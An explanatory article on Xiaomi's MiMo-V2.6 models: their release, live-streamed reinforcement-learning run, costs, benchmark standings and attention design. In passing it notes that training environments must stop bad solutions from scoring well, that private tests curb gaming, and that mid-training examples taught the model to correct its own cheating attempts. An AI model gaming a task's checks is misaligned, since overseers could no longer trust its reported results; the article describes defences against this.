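# Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro: the September 2026 open-weight release, how it was trained and how it ranks

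## Xiaomi's MiMo models and the September 2026 release

MiMo is a family of AI models from Xiaomi, the Chinese company best known abroad for its smartphones, electric cars and household electronics. In September 2026 Xiaomi released two new models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Anyone may download them for free under the MIT license, which also allows modification and commercial use. Most of the attention went to Pro's score of 46 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. The score was the highest of any downloadable model at the time. Some models that companies offer only through their own servers scored higher, as Dotson (2026) pointed out in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

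News reports date the release to either September 21 or September 22, and both are correct because of the time difference between the United States and China. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026) that the release came in the early hours of September 22, Beijing time. It was still September 21 in the United States, and Franzen's (2026) report for the American site VentureBeat, *'Better than DeepSeek'*, carries that date.

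### The basic terms

Language models read and write in tokens. In English text, a token is a word or part of one. "House" is usually a single token, while a rare word splits into several. Images and sound are also turned into tokens. According to Xiaomi's own technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026), which is the main source on the new models, the audio encoder produces 6.25 units per second of sound, or 375 for a minute of speech. Both models have a context window of 1 million tokens, the most they can take into account at one time.

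MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The formula for a taxi fare has two parameters, the starting charge and the price per kilometer, and someone with a pile of old receipts could work out both by trial and error.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, also called weights, anyone may download and run. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company could run such a model on its own machines. With a closed model, it would have to send its requests to the developer's servers. An open-weight model's training data is not necessarily public, although press reports often call such models "open source". According to the European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry, which covers an earlier model in the family, Xiaomi described the training data only at a high level. The technical report for V2.6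 likewise lists only broad categories (web pages, books, academic papers, code).

Pro uses a design called mixture of experts to avoid running every token through all of its trillion parameters, which would be slow and expensive. Nearly every layer contains 384 sub-networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks 8 of them for each token. As a result, each token uses only 42 billion parameters, about 4% of the total. This reduces computation, but whoever runs the model still has to store all the experts.

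An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns, using tools and reading their results. In April 2026 Xiaomi described how its previous flagship, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, wrote a complete compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, for a task from a Peking University computer science course. The model worked for 4.3 hours and made 672 tool calls. At turn 512 one of its changes broke two previously passing tests, and the model found and fixed the fault. The finished compiler passed all 233 of the course's hidden tests. Xiaomi chose this case as a showcase, so it is weak evidence of how often agents succeed.

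By itself, though, a language model only produces tokens. Other software, called the harness, has to run the commands the model writes, return the output and keep track of what has happened so far. MiMo Code, a harness that Xiaomi released in June 2026, runs in a programmer's terminal and, according to Franzen, keeps a memory from one session to the next. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's results. Xiaomi tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with seven harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved between 36.4% and 60.6% of the problems, depending on the harness.

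Training an agent requires environments, each consisting of a task, the files and tools for it, and a way to check the result. A typical coding environment holds a copy of a software project with a known bug, a description of the bug, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The full record of one attempt, including every turn and tool call, is called a trajectory, or rollout. In the compiler example, the trajectory would contain all 672 calls and their results. Trajectories in the V2.6 training runs were long, averaging roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

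In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. For example, if a model tries to repair the same bug 16 times and 4 of the repairs pass the tests, training makes the choices in those 4 attempts more likely and the choices in the other 12 less likely. Developers don't have to write correct solutions for the model to imitate, but they do have to build an environment in which a bad solution cannot earn a good score, which is a large part of the work.

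A step is one round of attempts followed by one update of the parameters. In Xiaomi's runs, each step covered 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 trajectories.

### From MiMo-7B to V2.6

The MiMo line began in 2025 with MiMo-7B, a text model for reasoning that has about 7 billion parameters. Xiaomi followed it with MiMo-VL for images, MiMo-Audio for sound and MiMo-Embodied for robots and other physical machines.

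The direct predecessors of V2.6 are much larger. In December 2025 Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of which are active for each token. Xiaomi's announcement, *MiMo-V2-Flash*, already presented it as a model for coding and agents and emphasized its low running cost. V2.6-Flash is almost exactly the same size.

MiMo-V2-Pro, which came out in March 2026, was an exception among the MiMo models. Xiaomi did not release its weights at the time, and customers could use it only through Xiaomi's own servers. It handled only text. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) gives it a score of 49 on the Intelligence Index, while its successor scored 46 half a year later. These scores don't show which model is stronger because they come from different versions of the index, which Artificial Analysis revises from time to time.

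Xiaomi resumed publishing its flagship model with MiMo-V2.5-Pro in April 2026. *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives its size as 1.02 trillion parameters with 42 billion active, the same as V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi trained V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens. For V2.6-Pro, the technical report lists 27 trillion tokens of text, followed by 3 trillion that mix text with images, video and sound. Xiaomi most likely took the text model it already had and trained it to process images, video and sound.

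The reinforcement learning changed most between April and September. For V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi had trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, safety and tool use, then combined their skills in one model by distillation, training it on the specialists' word-by-word probabilities. For V2.6, it trained coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity together in a single large run under the slogan "You Only RL Once", though a round of distillation still followed.

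In the same months, Xiaomi introduced HarnessX alongside MiMo Code. HarnessX is a research system that rewrites a model's harness (the instructions, memory and tools around it) without changing the model itself. Xiaomi reported an average gain of 14.5 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and test. It then varied the harness from task to task when training V2.6, so that the model would not depend on any single one.

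### Luo Fuli and the public training run

Luo Fuli leads the MiMo team and is the corresponding author of the technical report, which credits about 80 core contributors and some 70 others. On September 17, a few days before the release, she wrote on X that since V2.5 the team had spent nearly half a year on the single question of how far reinforcement learning can scale. She linked to a web page where anyone could watch the training of the two new models live.

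The page took its data directly from the training logs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026). It showed the scores the models were earning, the number of attempts, the time each step took, a running total of the computing cost, and results on coding tests as they came in. Xiaomi had not yet announced prices or final specifications, and the page listed the V2.6 series only as "coming soon".

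The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) recorded the progress of both runs around midday on September 17 in *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026). Pro was at step 12 and had made about 301,000 attempts at a cost of $806,349. Flash was at step 17 and had made about 426,000 attempts at a cost of $354,499. Together, the two runs cost about $30,900 an hour. The attempt counts are 12 and 17 times 25,088, so the step size on the live page matches the one in the later technical report.

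Each run ended after 30 steps, in less than six days. Franzen reports final costs of about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash. Thirty steps of 25,088 attempts each make about 750,000 trajectories per model. Some coverage can be read as giving that figure for both models combined, which would be half the actual total.

The final bills and the September 17 figures also indicate that steps became more expensive as training went on, assuming the live page and the final totals count the same expenses. Pro's first 12 steps cost an average of about $67,000 each, and its last 18 about $101,000. Flash's average rose from about $21,000 to about $38,000. Longer attempts are probably the main cause, because the models used more tokens per task as they improved. Both runs also had to restart after hardware and network failures, which may have added to the cost.

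The livestreamed figures are Xiaomi's own, and nobody outside the company could check them against the machines. But Xiaomi showed the curves before it knew how the runs would end, which left it less room to choose a flattering one afterwards. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the page one of the coolest public resources on large-scale reinforcement learning so far. *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), an admiring account of the release by 新智元, reports his remark and summarizes Luo's essay "The Hard Road to Scaling Up RL". In the essay, Luo calls the run very likely the largest single one in the open-source world to date, and the work of a team of dozens.

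Xiaomi promoted Luo to level 22, its highest job level, in September, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost cited in TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026).

### The parts of the release

Besides publishing the two main models, Xiaomi offered a faster version of Pro, a small model for researchers, and much of the material others would need to try reinforcement learning themselves.

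| Part | What it is | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | The flagship, with 1.02 trillion parameters (42 billion active); takes in text, images, video and sound | Download, or use on Xiaomi's servers |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | The smaller and cheaper model, with 310 billion parameters (15 billion active) and the same kinds of input | Download, or use on Xiaomi's servers |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed | A version of Pro that generates its output faster | Xiaomi's servers only |
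| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B after further training on data that MiMo generated | Download |
| Training environments and framework | About 7,000 tasks with ways to check the results, and software for training on them | Open release, announced in the technical report |
| Technical report | Xiaomi's account of the design, the training and the test results | Download |

On release day, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face, where most developers share open models, contained Pro, Flash and the 9-billion-parameter model, but no environments.

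On October 14, Xiaomi began redirecting requests for V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro, and requests for the smaller V2.5 to V2.6-Flash. It shut the older models down at 10 a.m. Beijing time on October 21, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). Prices stayed the same. The shutdown applied only to Xiaomi's own service, so anyone who had downloaded the V2.5 weights could keep running them.

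## The Artificial Analysis score and its rivals

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score of 46 is a weighted average of its results on ten tests. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, rather than relying on Xiaomi's measurements. Developers' own tables are hard to compare because developers choose which results to publish and often which harness to use.

When V2.6-Pro came out, the current version of the index was 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*.

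### The ten tests

Artificial Analysis announced the weights below with version 4.3 on September 7, 2026. Version 4.3.2 kept the same ten tests, with minor revisions to AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA. A private test is one whose questions or answers outsiders cannot see.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce finished documents for long business projects | 15% | Yes |
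| GDPval-AA | Complete professional work tasks and hand in the files | 10% | No |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across several business apps | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do complex technical jobs by typing commands | 10% | No |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 10% | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions (10%) and avoid giving false answers (5%) | 15% | Yes |
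| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 10% | No |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long texts | 5% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from many academic fields | 10% | No |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |

AA-Briefcase has the largest weight of any agent test. The model gets a task from a weeks-long business project, along with source files such as emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. It has up to 500 turns to produce the finished documents, without internet access. Other AI models grade the work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare it with a rival model's work on the same task to decide which has the better analysis and which looks more professional.

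The results determine an Elo rating, as in chess, where a competitor gains points by beating others. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 so the rating can be averaged with percentage scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in late October 2026, at 1812, which converts to 65.6%. At a weight of 15%, that adds 9.8 points to its index score.

The three models that grade AA-Briefcase come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models also compete in the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses three graders to limit bias toward any one model family, but all three could still give higher scores to a kind of report that Xiaomi's model doesn't write.

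Some of the other tests limit credit for partial success. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A model earns credit for each objective it completes, but gets none for the task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition it was supposed to leave intact. On GDP.pdf, which draws on 4,592 pages of documents, an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for the task.

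Private tests carry 45% of the weight in version 4.3. If a developer trains a model on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, the model's score will overstate its ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it added more private tests on September 4 partly to prevent such gaming. Tests with public questions and answers still carry the other 55% of the weight in V2.6-Pro's score of 46.

Agent work and coding make up half of the index. Xiaomi concentrated its reinforcement learning on the same areas, so the index probably favors V2.6-Pro more than one built mainly on general knowledge would. On the other hand, the tests are mostly in English, and only some include images. V2.6-Pro gets no credit for handling sound, video or Chinese.

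### How precise the score is

Luck can still affect an average of ten tests a good deal. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, each model attempts 66 tasks three times, making 198 attempts. If a model passes about half of them, chance could move its result by up to 7 percentage points in either direction (at the usual 95% level). The test makes up 10% of the index, so that would move the index score by up to 0.7 points.

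Errors on the ten tests partly cancel out, so a reasonable guess for the index's margin of error is about one point either way, and somewhat more for the difference between two models. This covers only random variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. Choosing different tasks would shift the scores further.

Changes in grading also affect the scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of its grader models and found that scores rose slightly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 40 on September 10, according to an Artificial Analysis post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026), and 39 eleven days later. A one-point lead is therefore almost no evidence that a model is better, though a seven-point lead is hard to attribute to chance.

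### The standings in September 2026

The next table shows how V2.6-Pro ranked at its release. All scores come from version 4.3 of the index or its patch 4.3.2. The cost column gives the average price per task.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Cost per task | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Closed | 53 | $7.63 | September 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 53 | $3.26 | September 7 |
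| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 51 | – | September 7 |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | Xiaomi | Open | 46 | $0.13 | September 21 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Closed | 46 | $3.74 (reported) | September 21 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | Closed | 44 | – | September 21 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open | 44 | – | October 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | Open | 42 | $0.25 | September 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Closed | 41 | – | September 21 |
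| Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B | Alibaba | Open | 40 | – | September 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 39 | – | September 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | Open | 36 | – | September 7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 26 | $0.05 | September 7 |

The September 7 figures and V2.6-Pro's score of 46 come directly from Artificial Analysis. Franzen took the scores for Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the firm's website on release day. He also gives 36 for a "DeepSeek V4.1 Pro", which is almost certainly DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an older model with that score in the official listing.

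Kimi K3's score of 44 has the weakest source. *Aufholjagd Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted article on a small German site, took the number from the news site The Decoder. The score fits the official ranking, which had Kimi K3 above GLM-5.3-Flash's 42 in early September. The Qwen model in the table has 2.4 trillion parameters and is probably Qwen3.8 Max, although the listing doesn't use that name.

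At least six closed models scored higher than V2.6-Pro on September 7. Besides the three at the top of the table, these included Claude Fable 5 (50), Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (48) and GPT-5.6 Sol (47). V2.6-Pro was seven points behind the two leaders.

V2.6-Pro ranked first among open-weight models, two points ahead of Kimi K3, which had shared the lead with GLM-5.3. The margin was narrower than the headlines about DeepSeek suggested, because DeepSeek's best model, seven points behind, had not been the open-weight leader. GLM-5.3, which is larger than GLM-5.3-Flash, must have scored between 42 and 45. The result is good evidence that Xiaomi had caught up with the best Chinese labs, but weaker evidence that it had passed them.

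### Why a score needs its version

MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 54 on version 4.0 in April. It tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for first place among open-weight models, six points behind the overall leader, GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By September 7, the same model had a score of 26 on version 4.3.

Other models lost points too. Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 on August 6 to 51 on September 7. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported July scores of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for Kimi K3, which later fell to 47 and 44. These drops of 12 or 13 points are much smaller than V2.5-Pro's 28, although they cover a shorter period and fewer revisions. An old score therefore can't be converted to a newer version by subtracting a fixed number of points.

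The revisions are meant to keep the tests hard. AI researchers call a test saturated once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, because it no longer distinguishes between them. Version 4.2, released on September 4, dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Three days later, version 4.3 introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. V2.5-Pro had evidently earned its best scores on the easier tests.

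Xiaomi's two flagships can only be compared fairly on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index. On version 4.3.2, V2.5-Pro scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, and V2.6-Pro scores 46. A 20-point gain in five months is very large, and it did not come from a bigger model, since both have the same number of parameters.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, warns that a difference in scores is not enough to identify which change caused it. Xiaomi changed several things between April and September, so the large reinforcement learning run may not explain the whole gain. V2.6-Pro can read images, so on GDP.pdf it receives pictures of the pages along with the extracted text. V2.5-Pro receives only the text, which is a handicap when the answer is in a chart. But that test has a weight of 10%, so images can account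 for only a small part of the 20 points. Better training for agent work is the most likely source of the rest.

### What the cost per task adds

V2.6-Pro costs $0.13 per index task. The firm calculates this by adding up the price of all the tokens a model reads and writes in each test, dividing by the number of tasks, and averaging the results with the same weights as the score. One reported figure for Grok 4.7, which has the same score, is $3.74. If that is right, a customer could run 28 tasks on V2.6-Pro for the price of one on Grok 4.7.

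The price difference is most useful for work that a program can check. A developer fixing a bug could have V2.6-Pro try ten times, keep a version that passes the tests, and still pay far less than for a single attempt by Grok. With a report, a person would have to read and judge all ten drafts, so one good draft from a more expensive model may be worth more.

V2.6-Pro also scored higher than two cheap models while costing less per task. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 at $0.25 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 at $0.18. This advantage was clearer than V2.6-Pro's two-point lead over Kimi K3, and it matters more to many buyers.

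The low cost comes from Xiaomi's low price per token, not from short answers. V2.6-Pro wrote 140 million output tokens during the tests, exactly the median for large open-weight models. At Xiaomi's price of $0.87 per million, they cost about $122. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but at $10 per million they cost about $1,500.

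Xiaomi's 99% discount on repeated input also lowers the cost per task. An agent normally resends its whole history at every turn, so much of the model's input is text that the server has already processed. The savings are large for a model that works in hundreds of short turns.

The $0.13 is therefore partly a business decision that Xiaomi could change, and it applies only to customers of Xiaomi's service. A company that downloads the weights pays for its own hardware, so its cost per task depends on how fully it uses the machines.

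V2.6-Pro costs more per task than its predecessor, which cost $0.05. Xiaomi kept its prices the same when it moved customers to the new model, so the increase probably comes mainly from longer attempts. Some of the 20-point gain may therefore come from the model doing more work on each task.

### The ranking since September

V2.6-Pro led downloadable models for about five weeks. In October DeepSeek released an updated model, V4.1 Flash 1017, which scored 45 on version 4.3.2 at $0.26 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. The two models were practically level, with scores one point apart.

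Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. It scored 55 on the same version, nine points above V2.6-Pro. Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, scored higher. The weights were not yet available, but Moonshot had promised them by November 4. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected K3.1 Pro to become the top open-weight model once they were released.

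Before that happened, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again, launching version 5 with nine tests on October 27. It removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, and made several of the remaining tests harder. It also added two tests. FrontierCode 2.0 grades whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's change to their code, and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks.

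Version 5 was hard on open-weight models. These are the scores on it:

| Model | Score on version 5 | Date of score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | October 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 57 | October 27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October 27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 | October 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | October 27 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | November |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 27 | November |
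| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | November 2 |

The two MiMo scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Xiaomi* and are for patch version 5.0.1. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is listed at 26 in Raschka's gallery, so it has not passed V2.6-Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 16 points ahead of V2.6-Pro on version 5, although its score of 46 matches the one V2.6-Pro got in September.

GLM-5.3, which was available before V2.6-Pro, scored lower than it on version 4.3.2 but is two points ahead on version 5. V2.6-Pro would therefore have lost first place even if no competitor had released anything new, because the tests changed. Two points are close to the margin of error, so the safest reading is that V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's October model are about equally strong, and that their order depends on the choice of tests.

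The gap to the closed models is more serious for Xiaomi. GPT-6 Astra gained four points in the move to version 5, while V2.6-Pro lost 16. A weakness in science and expert knowledge explains the open-weight models' results better than the rise in the share of private tests from 45% to 60%, which would hurt models that had seen the public questions in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of the open-weight models, is furthest behind on Terminal-Bench-Science and on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, and both tests are public. Most of the open-weight models scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which counts for 15% of the overall score.

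A closed model's score also depends on how much effort the customer pays for. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 58 only at its highest effort setting, which costs $10.04 per task. At its lowest setting, it costs $0.98 per task and scores 35, still above V2.6-Pro.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5, Beijing time, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). From then on, a downloadable model was clearly ahead of V2.6-Pro. Agent Arena, a separate ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave agents real work, also placed Kimi first among open-weight models. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still counted Kimi among the strongest open-weight models, 11 to 12 points behind the best closed ones.

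Kimi leads, but it is larger than V2.6-Pro and costs more to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active for each token, so it needs nearly three times as much storage as V2.6-Pro and more than twice the computation per token. On version 4.3.2, Kimi cost $2.11 per task, about 16 times as much as V2.6-Pro.

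## Architecture and pre-training

The language part of MiMo-V2.6-Pro has the same number of layers, experts and attention heads that Xiaomi's Hugging Face page lists for its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The design therefore can't explain the 20-point gain on the Intelligence Index, but it partly explains the low price, because Xiaomi built both models to need little memory on long tasks. On at least one coding test, most of the improvement over V2.5-Pro came before the large reinforcement learning run began.

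Both V2.6 models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer first brings in information from other tokens, a step called attention, and then processes each token separately, which these models do with the experts. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

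| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Layers | 70 | 48 |
| Layers with global attention | 10 | 9 |
| Layers with a 128-token window | 60 | 39 |
| Numbers that represent one token | 6,144 | 4,096 |
| Experts per layer | 384 | 256 |
| Experts used per token in each layer | 8 | 8 |
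| Pre-training tokens, text only | 27 trillion | 26 trillion |
| Pre-training tokens, mixed media | 3 trillion | 22 trillion |

### Encoders for images and sound

The model looks up a list of numbers for each text token. Smaller networks called encoders convert images and sound into lists of the same kind.

The image encoder has 681 million parameters. It cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each block of four squares into one token, so a screenshot of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens at full resolution. In 24 of its 28 layers, each square exchanges information only with the 64 squares before it and the 64 after it in the sequence. The encoder alternates between layers that order the squares by row and layers that order them by column, because row order alone would always put vertically adjacent squares a whole row apart.

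*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this design for Xiaomi in a 32-layer encoder. The encoder averaged 40.4 on 20 image tests, against 40.9 for one in which every square could draw on the whole picture, and needed 6.5 times less computation for attention. Total running time fell by only 13.5% on an 896-by-896-pixel picture, because attention is only part of the work. An older method that divides a picture into separate windows made the encoder noticeably worse at separating objects from their background.

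Sound goes through two networks. The first converts each second of audio into 25 frames of 20 codes each, and the other combines every four frames into one unit for the language model. At that rate, about 44 hours of speech would fit in the context window. Xiaomi trained the first network on 20 million hours of speech, music and other audio. Both V2.6 models output only text.

### Local and global attention

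An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it mixes in. In "Anna dropped the plate and it broke", the token "it" should draw mostly on "plate". The computer running the model keeps all the earlier keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

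With ordinary attention, each layer's cache and number of comparisons grow with the length of the text. Pro uses ordinary attention, which Xiaomi calls global, in only 10 of its 70 layers. The other 60 use sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw only on the last 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words.

Information can still travel further than 128 tokens, because a token at the far end of the window already carries information from the tokens before it. Six local layers in a row can pass information along for about 750 tokens. But an agent that needs a function definition it read 300,000 tokens ago depends on the global layers.

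The saving is easy to work out. Each global layer in Pro stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 192 numbers in a key and 128 in a value:

8 × (192 + 128) = 2,560 numbers per token

At one million tokens, the ten global layers store about 25.6 billion numbers. The 60 local layers add only about 20 million, because each keeps only 128 tokens. If all 70 layers were global, they would store about 179 billion. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 51 gigabytes instead of 358. Flash, with nine global layers and half as many keys and values in each, stores about 11.5 billion numbers.

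A server can therefore hold about seven times as many long sessions in the same memory. Attention computation also drops to about a seventh, according to *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026), a paper by Xiaomi's MiMo team on running the previous models. The benefit is small on short texts, because the cache is already small and the server still has to read the model's parameters. Xiaomi had to rebuild its serving software to get the saving, because the original version stored the full cache for every layer. Xiaomi estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs even less cache memory.

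### What the small window costs in quality

Xiaomi compared several attention designs on a 32-billion-parameter test model before it built MiMo-V2-Flash, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the results. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MRCR tests whether a model can find the right passage in a long conversation.

| Attention in the test model | MMLU | MRCR | Average of three reasoning tests |
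|---|---|---|---|
| All layers global | 57.3 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| 128-token window, no sink | 54.9 | – | – |
| 128-token window with sink | 58.3 | 34.4 | 46.3 |
| 512-token window with sink | 58.3 | 19.6 | – |

The "sink" solves a problem with small windows. Attention normally divides exactly 100% of its weight among the tokens it can reach, even if none of the last 128 is relevant. Xiaomi adds a learned number *s* to the calculation, so that the weight on token *j*, whose match score is *a*ⱼ, becomes

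exp(*a*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*) + the sum of exp(*a*) over all tokens in reach)

When no token matches well, exp(*s*) makes up most of the bottom line and all the weights stay small.

The larger window did surprisingly worse on long conversations. Xiaomi guesses that a 128-token window leaves all long-distance connections to the global layers, which then learn to handle them properly, while a 512-token window divides that work less clearly between the windowed and global layers. Xiaomi did not test this explanation. The one-point lead on MMLU could easily be chance, but the drop from 34.4 to 19.6 on long conversations is too large to dismiss.

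These tests used texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, far short of a million. For longer texts, the best evidence is V2.5-Pro's performance on GraphWalks, in which the model has to trace links through a huge network of points described in the prompt. At 512,000 tokens, V2.5-Pro scored 0.92 out of 1 on finding the points that lead directly to a given one, and 0.56 on finding those a set number of steps away. At one million tokens, the scores fell to 0.62 and 0.37, while the older V2-Pro scored zero on both. Xiaomi's main results for V2.6 include no comparable test.

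### The experts

In every layer except the first, eight experts chosen by a router run after attention, and the layer combines their outputs. The first layer instead uses a single ordinary network, which Xiaomi says makes early training more stable.

The router selects 8 experts in each of 69 layers, so a token in Pro passes through 552 of the model's 26,496 experts. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, it has about 38 million parameters, and all the experts together have almost exactly 1 trillion. That leaves about 2% of the model for everything else. The 552 experts that process a token account for about 21 billion of the 42 billion active parameters, and attention accounts for most of the rest.

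Nearly all the parameters are in the experts, so Xiaomi saved a great deal of memory by compressing only the experts, using the 4-bit format described below.

### Pre-training

In pre-training, a model predicts the next token in existing material, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Xiaomi pre-trained Pro on 30 trillion tokens and Flash on 48 trillion. Both models trained first on text alone, then on a mixture that included images, video and sound. The context length was 32,000 tokens at first and 256,000 later.

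Flash probably started from an existing text model, as Pro did. Its text stage used 26 trillion tokens, the same total that MiMo-V2-Flash had reached by the end of its second training stage in 2025. If Xiaomi reused that model, the first 22 trillion tokens were general material, and the next 4 trillion contained more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data.

Flash had about seven times as much mixed-media training as Pro. Xiaomi gives no reason, but a likely one is that Flash's direct predecessor, *MiMo-V2.5*, already had image and audio encoders, while V2.5-Pro handled only text. Because Flash trained on more tokens, the two models are closer in training compute than in size. Pre-training took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations for Pro and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for Flash, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

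### Mid-training on agent work

Pre-training teaches a model a lot about code but includes few complete examples of an agent at work. Xiaomi therefore added a stage called mid-training, in which the model still learned from existing material, but much of it was agent trajectories from coding, office, visual and research tasks. The rest included high-quality text, whole code repositories, images, video and audio. Some examples showed the model how to correct its own attempts to cheat on a task. Most of this training used a context of 256,000 tokens, and a final stage extended it to one million.

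Reinforcement learning depends on pre-training because it can only strengthen behavior that already occurs. If the model fails all 16 attempts at a task, there is no success to reinforce, but if it succeeds in two, training can make what it did in those two more likely.

The effect appears to have been large. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, V2.5-Pro scored 19.0. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that V2.6-Pro scored 58.4 before its reinforcement learning run and 72.6 at the end of it. Almost three quarters of the improvement on this test therefore came before the run, which Xiaomi publicized heavily. Mid-training probably accounts for most of that earlier gain, though it was followed by a short round of training on example solutions before reinforcement learning began. All three figures are Xiaomi's own, and it may not have used the same harness for both models, so the exact share is uncertain.

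### The change from AdamW to Muown

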